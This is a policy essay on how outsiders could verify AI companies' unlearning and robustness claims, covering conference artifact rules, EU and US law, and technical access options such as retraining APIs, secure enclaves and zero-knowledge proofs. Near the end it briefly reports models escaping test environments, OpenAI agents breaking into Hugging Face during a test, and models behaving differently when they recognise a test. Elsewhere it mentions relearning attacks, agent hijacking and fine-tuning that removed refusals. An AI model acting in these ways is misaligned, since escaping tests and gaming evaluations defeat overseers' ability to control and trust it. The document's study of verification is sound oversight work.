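USENIX Security accepted roughly 400 papers in each of 2024 and 2025. The share with an evaluated artifact therefore rose from about a third to nearly all, which is strong evidence that the mandate got authors to share something. The share with reproduced results rose from about a quarter to more than a third.

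Evaluators reproduced a smaller share of the artifacts after the change, but the count doesn't separate artifacts that failed from those whose authors never applied to have them reproduced. Only the availability check is mandatory. Authors who volunteered in earlier years had probably prepared their artifacts with care, whereas many of the newcomers may have applied only for the mandatory check.

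The extra reproduced results are also hard to attribute to the rule. Authors who had to publish their artifacts anyway may have found it easier to apply for the further checks, but the increase could have other causes, such as better tools for packaging software.

The table can't show whether the rule led any author to release a checkpoint, because a defence paper that came with only a few scripts counts the same as one that came with its trained model. Someone could answer this by checking which machine learning defence papers from the 2024 and 2025 conferences link to weights. Recording the excuses in the appendices would also show how often reviewers accepted each kind.

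Encouragement alone seems to do less. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that the share of papers with code at the main machine learning and vision conferences had stagnated at 40% to 50%, depending on the conference, even though papers with code received more than twice as many citations on average. They caution that releasing code may not be what causes the extra citations. They also report that it is easy to find repositories that have promised "code coming soon" for more than a year. A check before publication would catch the missing code.

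Passing such a check doesn't guarantee that an artifact stays usable. *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* (Ballon, 2026) describes a study in which Jelena Mirkovic, Qishen Sam Liang and David Balenson at the University of Southern California tried to reuse 97 code artifacts from two other security conferences. Each artifact had earned one of its conference's highest badges. The researchers generally spent no more than an hour on each and did not contact the original authors.

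About 12% of the artifacts were missing or incomplete. Another 23 needed hardware or software outside the ordinary setup the study assumed. Of the remaining 62, the researchers got 43 running within an hour, and 23 of those took less than ten minutes of active work. Three artifacts that had worked during evaluation no longer worked four months later.

Weights should last longer than code, because a file of numbers doesn't depend on other software to stay intact. But running the model still takes code that depends on other software, and often a specialised chip. A conference that wants a checkpoint to remain testable would therefore need authors to record the exact software versions and test settings used to produce the published score. USENIX already refuses personal websites and GitHub as the final location for artifacts, because it wants permanent access.

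### AlphaFold 3 and the waived rule

Journals also have sharing rules, which their editors can waive. In May 2024 *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold 3, a model from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs that predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together. *Nature* normally expects authors to share the code behind their results, but this paper came with pseudocode, a written outline of the algorithm, and no working code or weights. Scientists could use the model through a free website that limited daily predictions, prohibited commercial use and offered only a small selection of drug-like molecules.

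More than a thousand people signed an open letter to *Nature*, arguing that other scientists could not properly test the model or build on it and that the journal had not enforced its own policy. One of the paper's reviewers said he had asked for the code and never received it. *Nature* defended the decision in an editorial, saying that private companies fund most of the world's research and that journals should work with them so that their results go through peer review.

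Days after publication, Google DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months. In November 2024 it published the code and began giving the weights, for non-commercial use, to academics who applied for them. By then several other groups had started releasing their own versions.

The protest led to a gated release that *Nature* had not required, but it worked partly because thousands of biologists wanted to use the model. An unlearned model with 8 billion parameters is usually less useful than its public base model, so few people besides safety researchers would want it. Rebuilding the model also helps less with an unlearning claim, because a verifier needs the model the claim is about, while a biologist can use any model that predicts well.

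*Nature* published the full claims and waived the rule. It could instead have held the paper until the authors agreed on a release date, or given reviewers confidential access to the code and weights.

### A rule for defence papers

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose that authors list each safety claim, its scope and the artifacts needed to evaluate it. By default, authors would publish those artifacts. If publication would create a material risk, they would instead give access to a confidential panel or approved auditors. If even that were impossible, the claim could stay in the paper as context, but could not support a conclusion that a model is safe enough to release.

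Reviewers would check whether authors had chosen the right option, and a confidential panel could overrule authors who claimed more secrecy than they needed. Vishwarupe and colleagues call the last option "right-scaling" the claim. A paper whose main result depended on that option would not be suitable for NeurIPS as an empirical safety paper.

Their proposal would cover unlearning papers unevenly. It targets models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but training one of the *Deep Ignorance* models took about 2.3 × 10²², roughly 400 times less. It also covers smaller models if the paper evaluates how much they would help someone build biological weapons, but it is unclear whether a multiple-choice score on WMDP counts as such an evaluation. For public claims, they ask for checkpoint "identifiers" and instructions for rerunning the test. An identifier is enough if outsiders can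 query the model, but a relearning test needs the weights or an equivalent way to retrain the model.

A narrower rule could cover any paper whose title, abstract or conclusion claims that a model has lost hazardous knowledge, or that its safeguards survive an attacker who has the weights. The base model would determine what the authors had to provide.

| Situation | What the authors provide | What they may claim |
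|---|---|---|
| The base model is public | The weights of one checkpoint for each main claim, or just the adapter if training changed nothing else, with that checkpoint's own scores | That this checkpoint resisted the attacks described |
| The base model is private | Supervised access for testers chosen by the conference, including retraining and a control model | The same, with a statement of what the testers could and couldn't do |
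| The authors can't offer either | Code where possible, and results on harmless stand-ins | The scores from their own tests, without saying that the knowledge is gone or the defence is robust |

When the base model is public, the rule would let authors withhold a checkpoint for only a few reasons, such as a licence that forbids sharing modified copies, or hazardous abilities that the model gained during unlearning. Authors would not have to publish hazardous training texts or models they had successfully attacked.

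This rule would require Xiao and colleagues to release at least one of their unlearned Llama models, while Zhang and colleagues would need to publish only their gates.

Authors who train several versions could release the most robust one. The rule could prevent this by making them name the random seed for the public checkpoint before running the experiments.

Reviewers would judge the excuse for withholding weights and the wording of the claim when they read the paper. An artifact committee would check the weights after conditional acceptance, so authors whose papers are rejected don't have to prepare a release. This would also avoid most of the difficulty of hosting a model anonymously during review. A conference could adopt USENIX's penalty and withdraw its acceptance if the authors don't release the checkpoint. For a first offence or an honest technical failure, it could instead require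 them to narrow the claim.

Someone other than the authors would need to make decisions about restricted access. On Zenodo, which USENIX recommends, the owner of a restricted record normally decides who gets access. Authors who fear a refutation could approve friendly colleagues and ignore requests from experienced attackers. The conference could prevent this by setting the conditions for access in advance and hearing appeals.

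### Objections

Companies may stop submitting papers if they have to share models. The proposed rule lets them publish without sharing, but they could not make the strong claim. Some might still choose not to submit, and conferences would then receive less research on the most capable models.

Hicsonmez and colleagues respond to companies that withhold software to slow down competitors. They argue that if a paper explains the work well enough for others to reimplement it, withholding the software delays competitors only briefly, and if it doesn't, the paper has little scientific value. This argument works well for methods but is weaker for the weights of a commercial model, which competitors can't easily recreate even from a good description. For those weights, supervised access is the more reasonable demand.

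A release rule could also push inexperienced authors into publishing something dangerous. Most academic unlearning papers start from a public model, so this risk is usually small. It is larger for a group that trains its own biology model, and few machine learning reviewers are qualified to judge it. NeurIPS already lets reviewers send papers to ethics reviewers, who advise but can't reject a paper. A biosecurity specialist could advise in the same way on checkpoints that might be dangerous, with access restricted by default until they had given an opinion.

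Reviewers are already overloaded, and checking artifacts takes time. USENIX has at least two committee members review each artifact, which means nearly 800 reviews at the 2025 volume. Doing the same for all 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025 would take more than 10,000. But if 2% of those papers fell under the rule, NeurIPS would have about 106 to check. If two people each spent an hour per paper downloading a checkpoint and recomputing one published score, the total would be about 212 hours. Relearning tests take much longer, but the committee could leave them to outside researchers once the weights are public.

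Hicsonmez and colleagues propose a lighter check that doesn't require weights. Authors would submit their training logs, the model's raw outputs and the code that scores them. In a trial with five experienced reviewers, rerunning a short scoring script took about five minutes, and a longer one took between 45 minutes and an hour. Reviewers of an unlearning paper could use this check to confirm that a reported 25% on WMDP matches the model's recorded answers, but not to find out whether the knowledge would return after retraining. The researchers also acknowledge that authors could forge the files.

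Authors could also avoid a strict conference by submitting elsewhere. They can already choose between USENIX Security and the machine learning conferences. Many unlearning papers may suit only the latter, because USENIX wants machine learning papers to matter to the wider systems security community and to define who the attacker is. A rule would therefore work best if NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR adopted it together. But one conference might be enough to start. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that ICML, ICLR and ACL, a leading language processing conference, adopted earlier NeurIPS practices such as the reproducibility checklist and the ethics statement.

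Conferences have little influence over what companies publish on their own sites. Twelve leading AI companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Vishwarupe and colleagues, and the reports that accompany new models don't need a conference's approval. The same researchers argue that conference rules still matter, because those reports cite research from NeurIPS and governments use peer-reviewed work when they write standards. This gives companies some reason to want the credibility of peer review but doesn't oblige them to seek it. Anthropic announced its pretraining filter in its own post, so no conference rule would have required it to release the pair of models behind the result.

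## Can governments compel access to the weights behind a safety claim?

A government can order a company to open its systems and fine it for refusing. The European Union has gone furthest. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, against companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. These powers extend to model weights, but no law gives outside researchers a right to test a particular claim about unlearning or robustness.

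### What the European Commission can demand

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable models, which by default are those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. These providers must evaluate their models, reduce "systemic" risks such as a model helping people build biological weapons, and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties.

The AI Office's mildest tool is a request for information under Article 91. According to Mondaq's legal commentary *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a request can cover any documents or information needed to show compliance. It must give a purpose and a deadline, and warn that incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can lead to a fine. Article 91 doesn't cover the weights, but it can expose a company to a fine for an unsupported claim. A company might write in a blog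 post that unlearning removed a model's hazardous knowledge and face no legal consequence. If it repeats the claim in reply to the Commission and is wrong, it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

*Article 92*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself on two grounds. The AI Office may do so when the information gathered under Article 91 is not enough to judge whether a provider complies. It may also investigate systemic risks from the most capable models, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, and can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools,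 including source code".

Article 92 does not mention weights, but the detailed rules the European Commission issued in July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), explicitly let it request them. The rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can also request access to the infrastructure that hosts the model and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while using it. It can ask for any access the company's own employees have, and the company must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation.

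A relearning test requires retraining the model. The rules don't mention retraining, but the power very likely covers it because a developer's employees can retrain its models. The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so the Commission would need to explain why queries are not enough. If the claim is that a model no longer has certain knowledge, the Commission could cite Casper and colleagues on the limits of queries.

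The Commission can also make the company switch off logging of what the evaluators do. A developer that could watch a relearning test would learn which data and settings the evaluators used, and could prepare its next model for that test.

Evaluators would also need the model as it was before unlearning, to use as a control. Article 92 covers "the general-purpose AI model concerned", which could mean only the version on sale. But the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) treats versions with different safety measures, including few or none, as the same model. On that reading, the Commission could ask for both versions. For data filtering, it could ask for an unfiltered control only if the company had already trained one, because Article 92 does not oblige anyone to train a new model.

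### From a claim to an evaluation

Suppose a company sells a frontier model and reports that the model has unlearned hazardous biology. If the company relies on the unlearning to meet its duty to reduce systemic risk, whether the unlearning worked is a compliance question. The AI Office could ask for the company's test results, including any relearning tests. If the company's answers were inadequate, the Office could consult the Board, demand the weights by a set date, and appoint experts to retrain the model and the version from before unlearning side by side.

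The case for compelling access is much weaker if the company doesn't rely on the technique. A wrong result in Anthropic's filtering experiment on research models, for example, would mislead readers, but Anthropic would not have breached any duty to reduce risk, so the Commission would have little reason to ask for those checkpoints.

An outsider who doubts a claim can't demand an evaluation. They can try to prompt one, but the AI Office can decide not to act. Businesses that build on a model can lodge a formal complaint against its provider. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has also launched a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool. A researcher who had broken a similar defence could take the evidence to the scientific panel, whose alerts can lead to an evaluation.

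So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, dates the first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", to 24 August. Mondaq calls them legally binding. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also says companies must reply, but explains that a company that ignores a request risks a fine only after the Commission sends another. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the questions covered how much access developers give outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations.

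In early November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped their test environments. According to the Portuguese business newspaper ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that the companies had answered the first round and that the AI Office was analysing the replies. She added that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that it always starts with information requests but can open investigations. If the Commission needs months to establish what happened in incidents that made headlines, it is unlikely to investigate a disputed unlearning score soon.

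Even a thorough evaluation might tell the public little. The Commission's appointed experts must keep sensitive information confidential, and the Commission must protect business secrets in any proceedings that could lead to a fine. People might learn that the Commission had fined a company or closed a case, but not how quickly the unlearned knowledge returned.

### Evaluators under the Code of Practice

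Most outside testing in the EU will probably happen without Article 92, through evaluators whom the companies engage themselves. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act (Latham & Watkins, *EU AI Act*, 2025). Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess each model for systemic risk, unless they have already shown that it is as safe as a comparable one or they can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts (Future of Life Institute, *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing*, 2025).

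Signatories must also give evaluators adequate access, which can include a model's activations, its gradients and the versions with the fewest safety measures. Gradients, the values used in training to adjust each weight, help an evaluator find attacks, but a relearning test also requires permission to change the weights.

Under the Code, an independent evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and must reach its conclusions free from the company's control. But the company still chooses the evaluator, and a company worried about an unlearning claim could pick one with little experience of relearning tests. The AI Office is working on a system for scoring evaluators on qualifications and independence, which it presented to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external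 evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

The AI Office plans a workshop in January 2027 on evaluators who work inside a company with access like an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* lists among the open questions what these evaluators may publish, and on what grounds a company may redact or delay their findings. If evaluators could retrain a model but not report the result, their work would help the company and the regulator, but not readers trying to judge the company's claim.

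### American laws

American states have mostly required companies to publish safety information, without giving anyone access to models. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, does not let anyone demand a model's weights. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, though most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, and when they release a new model they must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part.

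SB 53 does prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A false claim that a model has lost its knowledge of biological weapons could be a violation, but the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that ran the usual tests and sincerely published a mistaken score would probably be exempt, so it would have little legal reason to let anyone run stronger tests.

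New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and relies on a similar combination of published frameworks and incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. How much these audits would help verify an unlearning claim depends on the auditor's task. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety framework without retraining a model.

Two California bills, as introduced in 2025, took other approaches. SB 813 proposed having private bodies approved by the attorney general certify AI models, and offered certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors. A certifier under SB 813 could have required access to the weights for certification, but developers would have been free not to apply.

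At the federal level, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House on 29 September 2026. They agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so the government can't use it to compel access.

### Treating a safety claim as advertising

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for any objective claim before they make it. If an advertisement cites particular evidence, such as test results, the advertiser must have it. Otherwise, the FTC decides how much evidence is enough by considering, among other things, how much harm a false claim would do, what better evidence would cost, and what experts in the field think is reasonable.

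The FTC can therefore win by showing that the company's evidence was too weak, without proving the claim false. It could challenge an unlearning claim without finding leftover knowledge in the model. It could argue that experts have known since at least 2024 that a near-chance score on WMDP is poor evidence of removal, and that the company did not run a relearning test even though one takes little compute compared with training the model.

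The FTC has already applied the rule to a numerical claim about an AI product. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. In 2025 the FTC alleged that independent tests had found it only 53% accurate on general text. Workado settled, and must now have reliable evidence for any claim about how well its products work.

A robustness claim in a system card could be treated the same way, particularly if the company repeats it to customers. A business choosing a model to handle its email has good reason to care whether the model resists prompt injection. The FTC also protects business buyers, so it doesn't matter that few ordinary consumers read system cards.

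The FTC's rules on deceptive claims are harder to apply to a developer's claim to have removed hazardous knowledge. The FTC acts on claims that are likely to affect people's decisions about a product, but few customers choose a chatbot because it can't explain how to grow a pathogen, and most of the people whom unlearning protects aren't customers. The FTC presumes that explicit claims matter to buyers, but a company could try to rebut that presumption or argue that a system card is a scientific report, not an advertisement. Careful wording would also help its defence, because "The model scored 25% on WMDP" is probably true and easy to support, while "The model no longer has this knowledge" needs much more evidence.

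The FTC can demand documents, written answers and physical objects during an investigation. Whether it could obtain a frontier model's weights this way is unclear, though it has made companies delete models trained on improperly obtained data. The agency would more often need the company's own test records, which could show that an attack succeeded in internal tests and the company didn't report it.

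According to Reuters, an FTC official confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It is not yet clear whether the inquiry will examine individual claims about unlearning or robustness. The immediate penalty for an unsupported claim would be mild, because a substantiation case usually ends in an order that restricts future claims, and the company is fined only if it breaks that order.

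### What happened when researchers got a right to data

The EU has given independent researchers a right of access in another field. Under Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, they can apply for internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must use the data to study systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content, or to assess what a platform does about them. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They must also make their results available to the public free of charge.

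The national regulator where the platform is based decides whether to approve the researcher. The platform then has 15 days to object, and can do so only if it does not have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. If it objects, it must suggest another way to meet the request.

These features would address several complaints about withheld checkpoints, because the researcher chooses the question, someone other than the company judges the company's reasons for refusing access, and the public gets the result. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the regulator chooses the question and the findings may stay confidential.

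But Article 40 of the Digital Services Act has been slow to give researchers access. The Act came into force in November 2022, and researchers could not use the vetted route until late October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect. A simpler right to access public data applied earlier, but platforms resisted that too. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. A three-year delay would matter even more for AI models, since a company may have replaced the checkpoint behind a claim several times by then.

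| Power | Who gets access | Are weights included? | What triggers it | Could it test an unlearning claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 91 | The Commission | No, only documents and information | A check on compliance | Only through the company's own records |
| AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission and its experts | Yes, if the request names them | Inadequate information, or systemic risk | Yes, if the claim bears on the company's duties |
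| EU Code of Practice | Evaluators the company engages | Depends on what the company grants | A signatory's model with systemic risk | Yes, if the evaluators may retrain the model |
| California SB 53 | Nobody | No | A misleading statement about catastrophic risk | No, but the state can sue over the statement |
| FTC substantiation rule | The FTC | Unclear | A claim without a reasonable basis | It tests the company's evidence more than the model |
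| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Vetted researchers | No, only platform data | An approved research project | No, but a similar rule for models could |

### Arguments over compulsion

Companies can object that every additional holder of the weights is another target for thieves. In spring 2026, when OpenAI offered the Commission access to a model with strong hacking abilities, a journalist asked how the Commission would protect it. A spokesperson promised precautions but gave no details, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The new rules require the Commission to check an expert's security arrangements before appointing them. They also let the Commission request access to the company's own infrastructure, so evaluators could retrain a model without taking a copy. The security objection applies strongly to handing over a copy, but much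 less to supervised work on the company's machines.

Governments may also lack the people to use their powers. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. The office has to oversee every provider of general-purpose models in the EU, and few of its staff are likely to specialize in attacking unlearned models.

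Computing costs are a smaller obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues reported a retraining run on a 6.9-billion-parameter model that took 34 chip-hours. If the work grows in proportion to size, the same run on a trillion-parameter model would take about 4,900 chip-hours, or roughly $15,000 at $3 per chip-hour. A model spread across many chips would run less efficiently, but even several times that sum is small for a regulator. People who know which attacks to try are harder to find, though the power to appoint outside experts helps with that.

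Supporters of compulsion argue that regulators otherwise depend on developers' goodwill. The Decoder reports that before August 2026 the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model without securing access, while Britain's AI Security Institute had been able to test it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the Commission's draft evaluation rules in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November several civil society groups wrote to EU leaders that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The groups asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results.

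Companies might respond to such checks by making fewer claims, mainly under rules that a claim itself triggers, such as the FTC's. A company that says nothing about unlearning has nothing to substantiate, and the public would lose useful disclosures, such as the raw scores in Anthropic's filtering post. Silence offers less protection from an Article 92 evaluation, which depends on the model's risks and the company's duties. Some caution would be welcome, since readers are better informed if fear of a legal challenge makes a company write "resisted the attacks we tried" instead of "robust".

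These powers do little about academic work, the source of most unlearning claims discussed so far. The AI Act excludes models that researchers develop solely for scientific research. Many of these models would also be too small to qualify as general-purpose models. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set the rough threshold at 10²³ training operations, about four times what each of the *Deep Ignorance* models took. Unlearning an existing public model takes far less computing than training those models did. The FTC rule covers commercial claims, so it doesn't apply to a doctoral student's conference paper.

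Governments have a simpler way to obtain weights from academics, because they fund much academic research. Since 2023, the US National Institutes of Health has required grant applicants to submit a plan for managing and sharing their data. A public funder could similarly require grant holders who apply unlearning to a public model to deposit the checkpoint behind their main claim, unless they can show that it adds risk beyond that of the base model. This would require no new investigative power, and researchers would take on the obligation before they knew whether their defence worked.

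## Could verifiers test the weights without their being published?

Funders can require academics to deposit their checkpoints because most academics' models start from public ones. A company with a private base model often has a good reason to withhold its weights, so a verifier would need some way to test them without publication.

To test a company's claim that it has removed hazardous biology knowledge from its frontier model, a verifier has to retrain the model on data the verifier chooses and do the same to the version from before unlearning. The verifier also needs to know that the file they are testing is the one the claim describes. The company can easily make this possible by publishing a hash of the checkpoint, a short string computed from the whole file that changes if anyone alters a single weight. The hash reveals nothing useful about the model, and anyone with access to the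 file can recompute it years later.

### Copies for approved people

Under a gated release, the verifier gets the weights and can run any test they have the resources for, but recipients can pass the file on. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly. The risk grows with the number of recipients. If each of 50 has an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

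Gated access therefore suits a model whose leak would be tolerable, such as a small biology model that adds a little to what is already public. It also helps a researcher who worries about careless users. It does not help a company protecting a flagship product, since a single leaked copy would expose the weights.

### Work on the company's machines

Outsiders can instead test the weights on the company's computers, under its security rules, and leave without a copy. In principle they could run any test the company's own staff could, but in practice they can run only the tests the company agrees to.

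Two government institutes have tested OpenAI's systems on terms that ordinary customers don't get. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on websites for its user, and later attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new vulnerabilities. CAISI first thought they were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent and got past the protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

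Britain's AI Security Institute got deeper access. TMCnet reports that OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, internal policy documents, versions of models with some protections lifted, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. The testing covered ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, included weekly meetings, and produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded with policy changes, further training and engineering fixes. This is OpenAI's own account of a success, but it is specific, and the institute could not have done the same work through the public product.

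Both institutes were testing whether safeguards hold, which doesn't require retraining. A relearning test would need further permission but little extra money, since the run estimated earlier for a trillion-parameter model would cost around $15,000 in computing. Staff cost more, at $480,000 for six evaluators over four months, assuming $20,000 each per month.

### Retraining through an API

The company could also let verifiers retrain the model remotely. They would send training data, the company's servers would compute the updates, and the verifiers would then question the retrained model. A fuller version would also give them the model's activations.

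The technology to test weights without downloading them already exists for open models, and model size is evidently no barrier. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an academic service in the United States, lets researchers remotely read and alter the activations of models as large as the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Tinker, a commercial service from Thinking Machines Lab, lets customers control the training objective as well as the data, and since late 2025 it has supported a version of Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. Tinker trains adapters and leaves the original weights unchanged, so it allows a somewhat weaker test than full retraining.

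For a closed model, the obstacles are the company's rules. Companies that sell access to retraining check the data customers upload, and those checks are meant to block material like that used in a relearning test on hazardous biology. Companies have reason to do this, since in 2023 researchers used OpenAI's retraining API to remove most of GPT-4's refusals with 340 examples. A verifier would need an exemption, and the company would need to vet anyone who got one, because a successful relearning test gives the verifier a model that answers dangerous questions. The company can limit that risk by returning only scores on an agreed test, but then the verifier can't read the answers and might miss, for example, that the model has relearned which multiple-choice letters to pick without regaining the understanding.

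This arrangement protects trade secrets well because the weights stay where they are. It costs little more than the computing and, unlike office visits, scales to many verifiers.

### Sealed hardware

In a supervised test, usually either the company sees the verifier's questions, and can train its next model on them, or the verifier sees the model. A secure enclave is a part of a chip that encrypts the data it is processing, which is meant to stop even the machine's owner from reading it. Before anyone sends it data, the enclave issues a signed certificate stating exactly which program it is running.

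A sealed test would go like this:

1. The company and the verifier agree on a program, for example "retrain the model on this data and report its score".
2. Each checks the certificate to confirm that the enclave is running that program and nothing else.
3. The company sends the encrypted weights, and the verifier sends the encrypted questions.
4. The enclave runs the program and releases only the score.

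The non-profit OpenMined ran a pilot of this kind of testing with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. It used GPT-2, an old public model with at most 1.5 billion parameters, in place of a Claude model, and public biology questions in place of confidential ones. The pilot showed that Anthropic and the institute could complete an evaluation this way, but it involved no retraining.

OpenMined has also arranged audits of real systems with a simpler method. Outside researchers write code using mock data, and the company approves it before running it on the real data. Researchers used this method to study recommendation algorithms at LinkedIn and Dailymotion as part of the Christchurch Call, a campaign by governments and technology companies against extremist content online. The method protects the company's secrets, but the company sees the researchers' code.

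In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 chips, sealing slowed most typical queries by less than 7% and had almost no effect on the speed of the largest model tested, a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama. A frontier model has to be split across many chips, so the connections between them need protection too.

Physical access to a server can be enough to break an enclave's seal. In October 2025, researchers with such access extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD enclaves using equipment that cost under $1,000. They could then forge the certificates that Nvidia's enclaves also depend on. A company has physical access to the servers in its own data centre, so a third party that both sides trust should hold the hardware for a sealed audit.

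Secrecy also makes it harder to attack the model well, because an attacker adapts by looking at what went wrong and trying something else. If the enclave returns a single number after each run, the verifier learns little about what to change. A longer output would help the verifier but give the company more reason to worry about leaks. Sealed hardware is therefore best for confirming a score on a fixed, secret test.

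### Proofs instead of trust

Cryptography can remove the need to trust the hardware. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the private numbers in it. The company would publish a commitment to its weights, similar to a hash, and then prove that the committed model produces the reported answers to a given test.

ZKAudit, which Waiwitlikhit, Kang and colleagues published in 2024, also covers training. The developer commits to its training data and weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can then ask for any calculation on either, and the developer returns the result with a proof. The researchers demonstrated audits for copyrighted material and censorship, among others, on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, with little or no loss of accuracy. ZKAudit keeps the weights and data secret but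 reveals the model's architecture, which OpenAI, for example, doesn't disclose for its flagship models.

A proof suits data filtering better than a relearning test does, because a filtering claim is partly about what happened during training, which nobody can determine from the finished weights. A proof could establish that no document in the training data contained more than a certain number of listed terms, but not that the list was adequate.

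Language models are much harder. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took just under 15 minutes on a single graphics chip to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over a text. Separately proving the answers to the roughly 1,300 WMDP biology questions would take up to 325 chip-hours, or about $975 at the $3 rate assumed earlier, which is affordable. Proving retraining would take far more. The 34-chip-hour run that O'Brien and colleagues report covered 305 million tokens. If each proof covers about 2,000 tokens and the time scales with model size, proving only that the model processed the text correctly would take about 20,000 chip-hours. That is more than training the model from scratch is estimated to take, and it leaves out the updates to the weights. Later systems may be much faster, but they would have to be hundreds of times faster to make this practical.

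| Option | Model size shown | Main cost | Claims it can test | Reason for withholding it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated release | LLaMA, 65 billion parameters | Handling requests; a leak is permanent | Almost any claim about the model | Moderate misuse risk |
| Work on the company's machines | Current frontier models, though for queries more than retraining | Staff time, perhaps $480,000 for six people over four months | Any, if the company allows retraining and supplies a control | Trade secrets, hazard, cost of moving large files |
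| Retraining API | About a trillion parameters, for open models and adapters | Computing, plus vetting of users | "The knowledge is gone", if verifiers choose the data | Trade secrets; hazard in part |
| Sealed hardware | GPT-2 in the pilot; 70 billion in speed tests | Under 7% extra computing, plus setting up and agreeing the program | Scores on a secret test; retraining if both sides agree the program | Trade secrets and private data |
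| Zero-knowledge proof | 13 billion for one pass; small classifiers for training | Hundreds of times the ordinary computing, or more | That a reported score is genuine; for small models, what was in the training data | Trade secrets except the architecture |

The five arrangements ease an author's fear of public refutation only to the extent that the company controls who attacks the model and what they may publish.

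### The pledges of September 2026

Until recently, outside testing mostly meant questioning a nearly finished model shortly before launch. OpenAI has let outsiders test early checkpoints before release since GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a broader exercise by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Companies gave METR their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored them. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, and the companies approved which private information could appear in the public report.

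In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. On 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding independent evaluators in the company with access like an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models deceive their developers, argued for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face attack because the trouble arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage inside the company before any release, much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

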